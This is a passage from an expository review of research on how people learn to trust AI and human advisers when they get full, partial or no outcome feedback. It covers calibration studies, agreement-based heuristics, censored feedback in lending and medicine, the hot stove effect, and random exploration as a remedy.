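| Average stated confidence | 74% | 74% |
| Overconfidence | 10 points | 6 points |

The gap between the students' confidence and accuracy narrowed because their accuracy rose, while their stated confidence was the same as in the other group. In a separate check without the equation, the same exercise lowered confidence from about 75% to 71% and left accuracy unchanged. So the summary probably made students less confident, which led them to use the equation, and its stated probabilities then raised their confidence again.

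The summary covered only the students' own answers, however, so they learned nothing direct about the equation. Afterwards, students who had received the summary still believed they had been right 54% of the time when they overruled the equation, when the actual figure was about 20%.

Liang, Sloane and colleagues (2022), in *Adapting to the algorithm*, compared single outcomes with summaries of accuracy. Students in Sydney judged which way a cloud of dots was moving and could ask to see an algorithm's answer after a one-second wait. They knew the algorithm was right 70% of the time on every kind of image, but it gave no confidence score for single answers. Without help, the students were right about 95% of the time on easy images and only slightly more often than chance on hard ones. The best policy was to ask for help on every hard image and no easy one.

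In one experiment with 162 students, some received a summary of their own accuracy on easy and hard images after every 80 trials, and others did not. Neither group saw the outcomes of individual trials in this stage. The summaries had no overall effect on how often students asked for help. Students who had practised only on easy images asked less often with summaries (15% of trials) than without them (24%). Liang and colleagues speculate that these students used the summaries to follow their own progress instead of comparing themselves with the algorithm. Practice on hard images, with the right answer shown after each one, did increase requests for help on hard images, from 30% to 40%.

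In a further experiment with 65 students, every summary showed the algorithm's accuracy beside the student's own. Half of the students were also told that they could get 70% of the hard images right by always using the algorithm, and each summary showed them how much better or worse they would have done that way. These students asked for help on 56% of hard images, compared with 47% for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. They got 65% of hard images right and the others got 63%, both below the 70% they could have reached with the algorithm. Because every student saw the algorithm's accuracy beside their own, the experiment can't show what effect that comparison had. Requests for help on hard images rose over the blocks, so the students were still learning, even though they had known the algorithm's accuracy from the start.

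### Learning caution from an AI's probabilities

An AI's probability can itself serve as feedback on a person's judgement. If a cell is cancerous, the person learns only that from the outcome, but a probability of 70% also shows that the image is hard to classify. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* tested whether such probabilities could improve the calibration of novices who were far too confident after seeing the outcome of each trial.

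The novices stated the chance that each cell was a *blast*, an immature white blood cell that can indicate cancer. After 100 images with outcome feedback, they judged another 100 and saw an AI's prediction each time instead of the truth. They then judged 180 images with neither. The AI was about 94% accurate, and participants knew this. Three groups of 100 saw its predictions in different forms:

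- The *original* display showed the AI's own probabilities, which were too cautious for so accurate a system.
- The *recalibrated* display stretched these probabilities to match the AI's accuracy, so most were close to 0% or 100%.
- The *categorical* display showed only "blast" or "non-blast".

The researchers measured each group's calibration with a linear-in-log-odds slope, where 1 is ideal and a lower value means people's probabilities were too extreme.

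| Display | Slope before seeing the AI | Slope afterwards, without the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.29 | 0.55 |
| Recalibrated | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Categorical | 0.29 | 0.33 |

Only the overly cautious display helped much. Cells that people called 90% likely to be blasts were blasts about 68% of the time before the display and about 77% afterwards. The group's squared calibration error fell by about a third.

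The recalibrated display probably failed because it looked so much like outcome feedback. A well-calibrated AI that is right 94% of the time must give probabilities near 0% or 100% on most images, and this one gave probabilities of at most 10% or at least 90% on over 80% of them. Almost half of the novices' own answers were already in that range, though they were right only about 70% of the time. Seeing such extreme probabilities from the AI gave them no reason to become less confident.

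The participants who improved had learned how cautious to be overall. Accuracy rose by 3 or 4 points in all three groups, with no reliable difference between them. An exploratory analysis also found that people's judgements had become hardly more informative once the researchers corrected for how extreme those judgements were. So the novices hadn't learned which cells to doubt more, much as Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's trained participants hadn't learned to tell hard questions from easy ones.

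The study can't rank the forms of feedback, because no group kept receiving outcomes or got a detailed summary of its own calibration while the others watched the AI. Every 50 trials, participants did see a kind of summary, the chance of a bonus their answers would have earned. As with a points score, they couldn't tell from it whether they were too sure or too cautious. The test took place in the same session as the training, so the improvement may not last.

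Participants in the experiment also did not learn how accurate the AI's probabilities were, because they never saw the correct answers beside them. The original display taught people the most about their own confidence, but a user who took it at face value would have badly underrated the AI. Its probabilities were off by about 19 points on a typical image, compared with 7 for the recalibrated version. The researchers conclude that a developer who softens an AI's probabilities for teaching should say so and keep the accurate ones available.

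Helping people calibrate their own confidence can change how they use an AI. In *Are You Really Sure?* (2024), people who had received such help more often followed whichever was more confident, themselves or the AI. They rejected fewer of the AI's correct suggestions but accepted its wrong ones about as often as before. Their final accuracy didn't improve reliably, partly because they were already right 78% of the time alone, while the AI was right only 75% of the time. Following the more confident of the two is a good rule only if both confidence levels match actual accuracy. If the AI is overconfident, people who have learned to be less confident in their own answers, but not to discount the AI's confidence, will defer to it too often.

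## Learning without being told who was right

In most of the experiments described so far, people who learned how good an AI or adviser was saw the right answer after each case, read a summary, or both. Many people who use AI get neither. Someone who asks a chatbot whether a clause in a lease is enforceable may never find out if the answer was right. But they still have an opinion, and can notice how often the AI agrees with it.

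Agreement carries some information about accuracy. Suppose each question has two possible answers, the user is right with probability a, the AI is right with probability b, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

chance of agreement = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

Pescetelli and Yeung (2020), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, use this formula to show what happens when people judge an adviser only by agreement. A user who is right 70% of the time will agree with an 80% accurate adviser in 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62% of cases, and with a 60% accurate one in 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 54%. The better adviser agrees more often, but a 20-point gap in accuracy becomes only an 8-point gap in agreement.

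| User's own accuracy | Agreement with an AI that is right 60% of the time | Right 80% | Right 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 52% | 56% | 58% |
| 70% | 54% | 62% | 66% |
| 90% | 58% | 74% | 82% |

The gap is multiplied by 2a − 1, where a is the user's own accuracy. That factor is 0.8 for a user who is right 90% of the time, 0.4 for one who is right 70% of the time, and zero for one who is guessing. The people who most need advice therefore learn the least about it from whether it agrees with them.

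A user who mistakes agreement for accuracy will also underrate any AI that does better than chance. If a calibrated AI shows 90% confidence, a user who is right 70% of the time will agree with only 66% of those answers and may conclude that the AI is overconfident. A user who knows their own accuracy could correct for this, but would need about 69 answers to tell whether the AI is right 60% or 90% of the time, while someone who sees outcomes would need about 11.

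### Weighing agreement by one's own confidence

Users can do better if they take into account how sure they were. When someone is certain of an answer and the AI disagrees, the AI is almost certainly wrong. When someone is guessing, disagreement tells them nothing. Pescetelli and Yeung call this way of judging advisers the *agreement-in-confidence* heuristic. If c is the user's confidence in their own answer, then

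estimated chance that the adviser is right = c if the adviser agrees, and 1 − c if the adviser disagrees

This estimate can replace the missing outcome in a delta rule, as it did in Pescetelli and Yeung's computer simulations, which used a learning rate of 0.1. Suppose a user thinks an adviser is right 70% of the time, and the adviser disagrees with them. If the user was 95% sure of their own answer, their estimate of the adviser's accuracy falls to 0.70 + 0.1 × (0.05 − 0.70) = 0.635, close to the 0.63 it would reach if they were told the adviser was wrong. If the user was only 55% sure, it falls to 0.675.

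Suppose a user is 90% sure on half the cases, guesses on the other half, and judges their own certainty accurately. This user is right 70% of the time overall. After 100 cases with an 80% accurate adviser and 100 with a 60% accurate one, there is about a 12% chance that the worse adviser will have agreed with the user more often. If the user weighs each agreement by confidence, the chance that the worse adviser comes out ahead falls to about 4%, because the guesses no longer add noise. The resulting accuracy estimates are still too low, at about 60% and 53%, so the heuristic is better at ranking advisers than at judging how accurate they are. It also depends on the user's confidence being informative, and people are often far too sure of their answers.

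### Four advisers over 500 trials

Pescetelli and Yeung ran three experiments to find out whether people learn without being told who was right. The advisers were virtual characters with photographs and recorded human voices, so the results concern human-like advisers rather than AI. None of the advisers gave a numeric confidence score.

In the first experiment, 46 people saw two boxes of dots for about a sixth of a second and judged which box held more. The researchers adjusted the difficulty to keep everyone right about 71% of the time. Participants marked an answer and their confidence, heard an adviser say something like "I'm sure it was on the left" or "I think it was on the right", and gave a final answer and confidence. Half heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong, and the other half got no feedback. Each of the four advisers spoke on 100 of the 500 trials, and no adviser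 spoke on the other 100.

| Adviser | Right overall | Right when "sure" | Right when not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, informative confidence | 80% | 100% | 60% |
| Accurate, uninformative confidence | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Inaccurate, informative confidence | 60% | 100% | 20% |
| Inaccurate, uninformative confidence | 60% | 60% | 60% |

Each adviser sounded sure half the time, so none could gain trust just by sounding surer on average. Pescetelli and Yeung call the advisers with informative confidence "calibrated", but they differ from the other advisers in discrimination.

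The researchers measured what people had learned in two ways. Every two blocks, participants rated each adviser's accuracy, confidence, trustworthiness and influence, and the researchers combined these ratings into one competence score. They also measured each adviser's influence by how much participants' confidence rose when the adviser agreed with them and fell when the adviser disagreed.

Across both groups, people rated accurate advisers and those with informative confidence as more competent, and were more influenced by them. Feedback made no reliable difference to these effects. Within the no-feedback group, however, the effects on ratings were borderline (p = 0.07 for accuracy and 0.05 for informative confidence), and Pescetelli and Yeung counted neither as significant. Without feedback, accuracy explained about 6% of the variation in ratings and informative confidence 4%, compared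 with 9% and 12% with feedback. The effects on influence were reliable in both groups.

So people learned something about their advisers without being told who was right. It is less clear whether they learned as much as people who got feedback, because with 23 people in each group the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The study also doesn't show how fast they learned, since the researchers saw no notable change over time and pooled all the blocks.

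The inaccurate adviser with informative confidence was right whenever it was sure and wrong 80% of the time when it wasn't, so someone who followed its sure answers and reversed the others would have been right 90% of the time without looking at the dots. On average, participants still rated the 80% accurate advisers higher than the 60% accurate ones. Li and Steyvers's participants had similar trouble with a score that pointed the wrong way, even though they saw every outcome.

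### When the adviser shares the user's mistakes

The agreement formula assumes that the user and the adviser make independent errors. If they tend to make the same mistakes, perhaps because they rely on the same sources, an adviser can agree often without being right often. Pescetelli and Yeung's second experiment, with 46 new participants, separated agreement from accuracy by setting how often each adviser agreed when the participant's first answer was right and when it was wrong. These advisers said only "left" or "right", without indicating their confidence.

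| Adviser | Right overall | Agrees overall | Agrees when the participant is right | Agrees when the participant is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, often agrees | 80% | 80% | 93% | 50% |
| Accurate, agrees less | 80% | 60% | 79% | 17% |
| Inaccurate, often agrees | 60% | 80% | 79% | 83% |
| Inaccurate, agrees less | 60% | 60% | 64% | 50% |

The accurate adviser who agreed less was the better one to listen to, because they contradicted the participant on about five out of six mistakes. The inaccurate adviser who often agreed contradicted the participant on only one in six.

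Without feedback, participants rated advisers who agreed with them more often as more competent, and their ratings showed no sign of tracking accuracy. Advisers' influence also depended mostly on agreement, but accurate advisers had slightly more influence, an effect at the edge of statistical significance. Weighing agreement by the participant's own confidence would produce this small advantage, because the accurate advisers disagreed mainly when the participant was wrong, and people tend to be less sure of their wrong answers.

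When people received feedback, accuracy affected their judgments of advisers most, but agreement still had some effect. They rated the agreeing advisers higher and followed them more, even though the feedback tones showed that the advisers in each pair were equally accurate. People might also favor an AI that tended to agree with them, and those who never saw outcomes would have little chance of noticing its bias.

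The third experiment tested more directly whether people use their own confidence. The 48 participants in the analysis met three advisers who were each correct 70% of the time and agreed with them 58% of the time. The advisers differed only in when they agreed. One agreed with 80% of the correct answers that participants were very sure of and 60% of those they were unsure of. Another did the reverse, and the third agreed with 70% of correct answers regardless of confidence. All three agreed with 30% of wrong answers.

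The three advisers agreed with participants equally often and were right equally often. Participants who received no feedback gave the highest ratings to the adviser who agreed with them when they were sure, and that adviser also influenced them most. With feedback, the order reversed, and participants preferred the adviser who agreed with them when they were unsure, which makes sense because confirmation is more useful to someone in doubt.

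The evidence only partly supports the heuristic. Without feedback, the favoured adviser's lead over the evenly agreeing one was reliable, but its lead over the adviser who agreed when people were unsure was not. The heuristic predicts that the adviser who agreed when people were unsure should come last, but the evenly agreeing one did, by a small margin. When Pescetelli and Yeung compared the two no-feedback strategies on all three experiments, weighted agreement predicted people's final confidence slightly better than simple agreement.

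In three randomized experiments, Lu and Yin (2021, *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*) found that when people had no information about a machine-learning model's performance, they based their reliance partly on how often it agreed with them in cases where they were confident. The effect changed once they learned the model's overall accuracy.

An adviser's stated confidence is a less promising substitute for feedback. *The Role of Adviser Confidence during Advice-Taking* (Woo, 2025) tested whether people could use a human adviser's confidence, in place of outcomes, to learn which information in a task to rely on. Two experiments found limited evidence that they did.

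### Conversations with a language model

Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, found no such learning when the adviser was a chatbot. Students first answered 30 two-option questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, and stated how sure they were of each answer. Each student then discussed five of these questions with OpenAI's GPT-4.5 (since retired) for up to five minutes each. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for, and it displayed no confidence score.

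In the first four conversations, the model argued for the right answer every time (the helpful version) or the wrong answer every time (the unhelpful version). In the fifth, it always disagreed with the student, and the researchers recorded whether the student switched to its answer. They randomly assigned 420 students to either see or not see the right answer after each conversation. Some students got a one-line hint naming the model's answer instead of a conversation.

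For the fifth question, the researchers chose the one that each student had answered correctly with the most confidence. The model's advice was therefore wrong regardless of its record, and every student who followed it made a mistake.

| Form of advice | Followed it after four right answers | Followed it after four wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, no feedback | 38% | 48% |
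| One-line hint, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| One-line hint, no feedback | 19% | 16% |

With feedback, four outcomes were enough to make a large difference. Without feedback, the model's record made no reliable difference, and the 10-point gap in favour of the model that had always been wrong could be due to chance. A good record can also make people trust a model too much, since 67% of the students who had seen one gave up a correct answer that they had typically been about 95% sure of.

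In two earlier experiments, the fifth question was one the student had been least sure of. With feedback, the helpful model persuaded 95% of students and the unhelpful one 61%. Without feedback, they persuaded 90% and 89%. Because these experiments took place at different times with different students, Jones and colleagues repeated the comparison with random assignment.

Students without feedback noticed some of the model's errors. In the first four conversations of the large experiment, the model persuaded 81% of the students who disagreed with it when it argued for a true answer and 48% when it argued for a false one. But students who had resisted its false claims trusted it no less in the fifth conversation. In one of the earlier experiments, students without feedback rated the helpful model as wrong less often than the unhelpful one, yet followed both equally. Jones and colleagues suggest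 that the students may have been sure enough to keep their own answers but not sure enough to conclude that the model was unreliable.

People also relied heavily on the model from the start. In the first conversation of a fourth experiment, where everyone got feedback, a language model persuaded 83% of the people who disagreed with it, compared with 50% for human advisers. Seeing outcomes mostly led people to trust the model less, so users who never see them may keep the trust they started with.

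### Why the two studies differ

The agreement-in-confidence heuristic predicts both results, though they look contradictory. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, the model agreed with each student on exactly two of the first four questions, whether it was helpful or unhelpful. Students had been about 90% sure of these four answers and right on half of them. The heuristic therefore estimates the model's accuracy as (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.1 + 0.1) ÷ 4 = 50% in both cases. The helpful model agreed with the two right answers and the unhelpful one with the two wrong answers, but a student who was equally sure of all four couldn't tell the difference. Jones and colleagues note that their design may have prevented students from learning this way.

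Agreement would have been a poor guide to the AI's accuracy even if the researchers had left it to chance. They had chosen questions that people tend to get wrong, and students got about 49% of them right, no better than guessing. Across all four experiments, 45% of the answers that people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. By the agreement formula, a user with 49% accuracy would agree with a perfect AI 49% of the time and with one that is always wrong 51% of the time. Pescetelli and Yeung's participants were right 71% of the time, so they could use their own opinions to judge advisers. In the same study's simulations, agents who were poor at the task could hardly tell good advisers from bad ones.

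The number of trials also matters. Pescetelli and Yeung's participants heard from each adviser 100 or more times, while the students had four conversations before the test. Even a user who is right 70% of the time would agree with a perfect AI on only 2.8 of 4 questions on average, and with an always-wrong AI on 1.2. Pescetelli and Yeung's participants could also compare several advisers, while each student dealt with one. Still, 100 conversations would not have helped students whose own answers were no better than guesses.

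Free conversation may have made learning harder, because the model could defend a point that seemed implausible. The model persuaded 42% of students in the fifth conversation, while the one-line hints persuaded 17%. But students without feedback didn't learn from the hints either, so the model's skill at arguing can't be the whole explanation.

Neither study included a numeric confidence score, and the effect of leaving it out is harder to judge. A score would let users check the AI against the few things they know well. If an AI is 98% sure of something that a user knows to be false, the user has reason to doubt its other 98% answers too. In Pescetelli and Yeung's first experiment, the words "I'm sure" allowed people to make this kind of check, and they seem to have done so to some extent. However, without feedback, users often fail to notice that an AI's scores are too high or too low.

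Participants in these experiments also received feedback on either every decision or none. Real users often see the outcomes of only some decisions, which can mislead them.

### Feedback in other studies of people and AI

Most studies of people working with AI have not told participants whether their decisions were right. Berger, Burton and colleagues found such outcome feedback in only 10 of the 74 studies they re-analysed, and they cite a survey that found it in just 6 of 124. They also measured *synergy*, which is how much better a person and an AI do together than the better of the two does alone. It averaged 0.12 standard deviations with feedback and −0.17 without it. Neither figure is clearly different from zero, and the researchers describe the evidence for a difference between them as tentative.

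Feedback made a larger difference when the AI explained its answers. With explanations but no feedback, synergy was −0.31, meaning that people working with the AI did worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. With both explanations and feedback, synergy was 0.30, although its uncertainty interval includes zero. When the AI gave no explanations, feedback made no detectable difference. Berger, Burton and colleagues suggest that explanations help mainly when people can use feedback to check how reliable the AI is. The conversations in Jones and colleagues' study are consistent with this, because without feedback the model's arguments were equally persuasive whatever its record.

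These comparisons are correlational, and the results with both feedback and explanations come from only four papers. Researchers may give feedback more often in tasks where people and AI would work well together anyway. The direction of the effects stayed the same when Berger, Burton and colleagues controlled for other study features one at a time, but this can't rule out differences that nobody recorded. Jones and colleagues assigned feedback at random, but their model argued for whatever answer the researchers chose. Their experiment measures how feedback changes trust, but not how much it would improve people's decisions with an AI meant to give correct answers.

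## Seeing outcomes only for the advice that was followed

Suppose an AI scores each loan applicant's chance of repaying, and a lender approves only people with high scores. Out of 100 applicants, the lender approves 50, and 35 of them repay. The lender now knows that people with high scores repay about 70% of the time, but doesn't learn whether the other 50 would have repaid.

A lender that sees outcomes only for the applicants it approves gets *censored feedback*. The lender most needs to know how well the score separates borrowers who repay from those who default, but it can't check this without outcomes from both high and low scorers.

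| | Would repay | Would default |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 35 | 15 |
| Rejected, if the score works | 10 | 40 |
| Rejected, if the score is worthless | 35 | 15 |

The lender sees only the top row, which is the same in both cases. If 20% of the rejected applicants would have repaid, the score sorts people well. If 70% would have, the score is no better than choosing applicants at random, and the lender has turned away 35 good customers.

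A lender who approves everyone above 60% can compare repayment at 65% with repayment at 95% and assume that the trend continues below 60%. That gives some information about the score, but it is less reliable than experience with low scorers would be.

### Why a weak score can look good

Einhorn and Hogarth used this kind of reasoning in 1978 to explain the *illusion of validity*, people's persistent confidence in poor judgements, and restated it in *Behavioral Decision Theory* (1981). People evaluate their judgement by what happens after they act on it, but they usually see no outcome for anyone they reject. The share of good outcomes among those they choose depends on many things besides the quality of their judgement.

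The repayment rate among approved applicants depends on the *base rate*, the share of all applicants who would repay. If 70% of applicants would repay, a lender who approves people at random will see about 70% of the loans repaid. The repayment rate also depends on the *selection rate*, the share of applicants the lender approves. If the score helps predict repayment, approving fewer people raises the repayment rate, because only the highest scorers remain.

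The table gives invented examples of the repayment rate a lender would see. In these examples, the score and people's tendency to repay both follow bell curves. The weak score has a correlation of 0.3 with that tendency, so it explains only 9% of the variation among applicants.

| Applicants who would repay | Worthless score | Weak score, half approved | Weak score, top tenth approved |
|---|---|---|---|
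| 50% | 50% | 60% | 71% |
| 70% | 70% | 78% | 86% |

A lender who sees 86% of loans repaid has little reason to suspect that the score is weak.

Being chosen can also make a good outcome more likely, which Einhorn and Hogarth call a treatment effect. If the loan turned a third of the would-be defaulters into payers, perhaps by keeping their businesses open, the repayment rate would rise from 86% to 91%, and even with the worthless score it would rise from 70% to 80%. Their example is a waiter who gives better service to the customers he expects to tip well, which makes his predictions come true. Hogarth (2015) retells the story of an early twentieth-century New York physician who was famous for spotting typhoid early. He felt patients' tongues before making his diagnosis, and he was invariably right because his hands were spreading the disease.

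People's memory for outcomes adds to the illusion. Einhorn and Hogarth cite experiments by the psychologist William Estes in which people remembered how many times something had happened rather than what proportion of the time it happened. A lender with this habit remembers the 35 loans that were repaid, thinks less about the 15 that failed, and thinks even less about the 50 that were never made.

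Einhorn and Hogarth wrote about people's confidence in their own judgement, not in an AI. Their arithmetic holds whoever does the selecting, so a weak AI score would produce the same misleadingly good record. Their work doesn't address whether people overlook the missing cases as readily when the judgement is an AI's.

### How people fill in the missing outcomes

Elwin, Juslin, Olsson and Enkvist proposed in 2007 that when people don't see an outcome, they fill in the one they expected, an idea they called *constructivist coding*. A lender who does this remembers the 50 rejected applicants as people who would have defaulted, and concludes that only 35% of the 100 applicants are good risks. A lender who counts only visible outcomes concludes that 70% are. The true figure could be anywhere from 35% to 85%.

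People can strengthen a belief without any evidence by filling in outcomes they never saw. Suppose a lender thinks that people with low scores repay 40% of the time, rejects them all, and mentally records each as a default. Under the delta rule with a learning rate of 0.1, the lender's estimate falls to 36% after one rejection, 32% after two and 14% after ten.

*Learning to Make Selection and Detection Decisions* (Stewart, Mumpower and Holzworth, 2012) compared people who got feedback on every trial with people who got it only after positive decisions, much as an employer sees how someone performs only after hiring them. Participants judged cases from several cues, without AI advice, and the share of good cases was 20%, 50% or 80%.

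Full feedback gave the best performance, but after 300 trials the difference was small. People with censored feedback generally made fewer positive decisions, as expected if they remembered rejected cases as bad. When only 20% of cases were good, the two groups eventually made positive decisions about equally often, though the group with censored feedback took longer to reach that rate. In that condition, assuming that a rejected case was bad would usually have been correct. Stewart and colleagues count their results as partial support for constructivist coding, and their simulations suggest that the pattern may reflect overconfidence on trials without feedback.

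When people don't see outcomes, they can also use other sources to judge advice. In an experiment in *The Delusional Hedge Algorithm as a Model of Human Learning* (2024), participants who weren't shown outcomes put more trust in a source that agreed with one they already relied on.

### The hot stove effect

People who have a bad experience with something tend to avoid it, so they never get the experiences that would correct an unfair impression. If their impression is too favourable, they try the thing again and find out that they were wrong. Jerker Denrell and James March named this the *hot stove effect* in 2001, after Mark Twain's story of a cat that sits on a hot stove lid once and never again sits on a stove lid, hot or cold.

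Suppose an AI recommends restaurants with a confidence score of 80%, and the user likes 80% of the restaurants it recommends at that score. The user likes 70% of the restaurants they choose without help, so they should follow the AI whenever they believe it is right more than 70% of the time. They start by estimating that it is right 80% of the time, and update this estimate by the delta rule with a learning rate of 0.1. Of the AI's first ten suggestions, only the second and third are bad.

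| After suggestion | Quality | Estimate if the user sees every outcome | Estimate if the user sees only the suggestions they follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Good | 82% | 82% |
| 2 | Bad | 74% | 74% |
| 3 | Bad | 66% | 66% |
| 5 | Good | 73% | 66% |
| 7 | Good | 78% | 66% |
| 10 | Good | 84% | 66% |

After the third suggestion the user's estimate is below 70%, so they go back to choosing for themselves. The next seven suggestions are good and would have restored their trust, but the user never tries those restaurants. The user with full feedback, who perhaps hears about each place from friends, regains trust after two more suggestions.

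Ordinary bad luck is enough to cause this. Across every possible order of good and bad suggestions, about 20% of such users have given up by the fifth suggestion, although all of them would do better to carry on. With a fixed learning rate of 0.1, every user gives up eventually, since four bad suggestions in a row bring even an estimate of 100% down to 66%. Slower learning is safer, and with a rate of 0.03, a user who starts at 80% would give up right away only if the first five suggestions were all bad.

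In this example, experience corrects trust that is too high but not trust that is too low. Suppose the AI shows 90% for places that the user likes only half the time, and the user believes the score. If bad and good suggestions alternate, beginning with a bad one, the user's estimate goes from 90% to 81%, 83%, 75%, 77% and 69%, and the user stops following the suggestions after five meals. A user who starts with an estimate of 60% for an AI whose suggestions they would like 80% of the time never tries it, and so never learns that the estimate is too low.

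*Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) proves that the effect appears whenever people take fewer samples after a bad start, even if they don't stop sampling altogether. In one example, a learner draws two payoffs from a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If their average is positive, the learner draws ten more, and if it is negative, only one more. The learner then estimates the average payoff by weighting all the draws equally. These estimates are still too low, averaging −0.14, and 59% of learners end up with one below zero.

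The bias arises because new payoffs dilute a good start more than a bad one. If the first two payoffs average 1, ten more follow, and the expected final average is 1/6. If the first two average −1, only one more follows, and the expected final average is −2/3. Denrell proves that the same bias affects a delta-rule learner. Someone who consults an AI less often after a few early mistakes, but does not stop using it, could therefore also end up underrating it.

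Even ideal reasoning doesn't entirely remove the pattern. Denrell considers learners who apply Bayes' rule correctly and start with an accurate idea of how good such options usually are. Their beliefs are right on average, but if payoffs and starting expectations both follow bell curves, most of these learners end up with beliefs below that average, balanced by a minority with strongly favourable beliefs.

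Denrell cites experimental support for the hot stove effect in individuals, including research on risk taking, and a study that uses the effect to explain why people underestimate how trustworthy others are. None of this evidence concerns AI, so applying it to confidence scores is an extrapolation. People's starting beliefs may also matter a good deal. A user who firmly trusts the displayed 80%, like the counting learner who began with the equivalent of 100 past answers, would keep following the advice after the two bad restaurants.

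### When the AI advises against acting

A person who follows an AI's restaurant recommendation finds out whether it was right. In lending and medicine, the outcome a person sees depends on whether they act, and the AI sometimes advises against acting, so following its advice may not show whether it was right.

| | The doctor performs a biopsy | The doctor doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| AI: probably malignant | Learns whether the AI was right | Learns nothing soon |
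| AI: probably harmless | Learns whether the AI was right | Learns nothing soon |

A doctor who trusts the AI too much when it advises a biopsy will find out, because too many of the biopsies come back clean. If the doctor trusts it too much when it advises against a biopsy, the mistake may not come to light for years, if ever. For example, if lesions that the AI rates 5% likely to be malignant are malignant 15% of the time, a doctor who leaves them alone will see no sign of this in daily work. The part of the hot stove effect in which excessive trust corrects itself therefore applies only to advice to act.

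*Is Your Machine Better Than You?* (de Véricourt and Gurkan, 2023) models this situation mathematically. A person supervises a machine that makes repeated high-stakes recommendations, such as whether to perform a biopsy. The person tries to make the best choice in each case rather than to experiment, and finds out whether the machine was right only if they decide to act.

In some conditions, the person in the model hesitates forever, regularly overruling the machine but never ignoring it completely. In others, the person may come to believe wrongly that the machine is better. ESMT Berlin's *Machines can make better decisions than humans*, a summary from the business school where both researchers work, concludes that someone who keeps overruling an algorithm is not necessarily averse to algorithms, because they may never learn from their work how good the algorithm is.

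The model is the closest AI research to the restaurant example, and it has no human participants. So no study has directly measured how many people give up on a good AI after early bad luck, how long they stay away, or whether a numeric score makes them more or less likely to give up.

### Selective labels in lending, bail and medicine

Developers have the same problem when they test an AI on past cases. The data contain the true outcome, or label, only for cases in which somebody made a particular decision, a problem machine-learning researchers call *selective labels*. A table of accuracy at each score can therefore be wrong for the people the AI will assess.

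Bail is the standard example, and *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains it using 2017 work by Lakkaraju and colleagues. A risk score predicts whether defendants will miss their court date or commit another crime if released. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail, nobody can find out whether they would have done either. In medicine, this problem has been known as *verification bias* since at least 1983. According to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), which concerns diagnosing heart disease from electrocardiograms, estimates of a test's accuracy can be wrong when doctors send only some patients for the definitive test. Treatment can also hide outcomes. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) studies neurological patients whose recovery nobody observes because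 of earlier treatment decisions.

*Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) simulates a lender that repeatedly trains a scoring model on the loans it has approved. About 1.4% of the borrowers the model rated safest defaulted when it was tested on past approved loans, compared with about 21% when it was tested on the full range of new applicants. The past loans had already been screened by an earlier version of the model, so they included few bad risks.

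People can also come to see an AI as underconfident at a given score if they use their own judgement to decide when to follow its advice. Imagine 100 applicants whom a calibrated AI gives a 60% chance of repaying. A loan officer interviews them and approves the 50 who seem more reliable, and 38 of those repay. The officer sees a repayment rate of 76% and concludes that the AI is underconfident, but only 22 of the 50 rejected applicants would have repaid, so the AI's score was right for the whole group. The officer has learned how often applicants with a score of 60% and a good interview repay, and would overestimate repayment at that score if the bank dropped the interviews.

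### Paying to see the missing cases

The direct remedy is to act on a random sample of the cases one would normally reject. In the first example, the lender could approve a few low scorers at random. About four test loans would be enough to tell a 20% repayment rate from a 70% one, by the same rule of thumb that gives 11 answers for telling 60% from 90%. Suppose each repaid loan earns $100 and each default loses $200. If the score works, the four loans lose about $560 on average. If it is worthless, they earn about $40 on average, and the lender finds more customers worth lending to. Smaller differences take many more loans, about 96 to tell 60% from 70%. The choice must be random, because test loans to the most promising rejects would repeat the loan officer's mistake.

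The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) does something similar by auditing some tax returns at random. *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (2022) used about 72,000 of these random audits, covering 2010 to 2014. In 2014 alone, the agency also audited about 792,000 returns that it had picked as risky. According to *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (2022), the agency uses the random audits to estimate how much tax people fail to pay and to help train the models that pick risky returns. The random audits take time that auditors could have spent on returns where the agency expected to recover more money, and they burden taxpayers whom nobody suspected of anything.

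The loss from random choices can be small. In *JUBILEE* (2026), a simulation of debt collection with a million borrowers in each run, making 8% of decisions at random over nine months lowered the existing system's average score by about half a percent. The score is a stand-in for money, and the comparison leaves out the effect on cash from full settlements.

Decision-makers can lose less from experimenting by choosing which cases to try. *Generalization Error Bounds for Learning under Censored Feedback* (2024) describes accepting some cases just below the usual threshold, with a higher probability for those nearest to it, since a bank may lose more on applicants with the lowest scores. *Adaptive Bounded Exploration and Intermediate Actions for Data Debiasing* (2025) adds a smaller trial, such as a small loan or an internship in place of a job. The lender loses less if a small loan goes bad,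 but it gives up some business from good customers who wanted to borrow more, and repaying a small loan is weaker evidence that the person could repay a large one. However, experimenting only near the threshold reveals little about a group whose scores are wrongly very low.

That last problem may need broader random approvals. *Algorithmic Censoring in Dynamic Learning Systems* (2023) simulated a system that had wrongly stopped approving one group of applicants altogether. When the system approved some rejected applicants at random and let others improve their applications and reapply, its approval rate for the group rose to 53%, compared with 59% if it had never stopped approving them.

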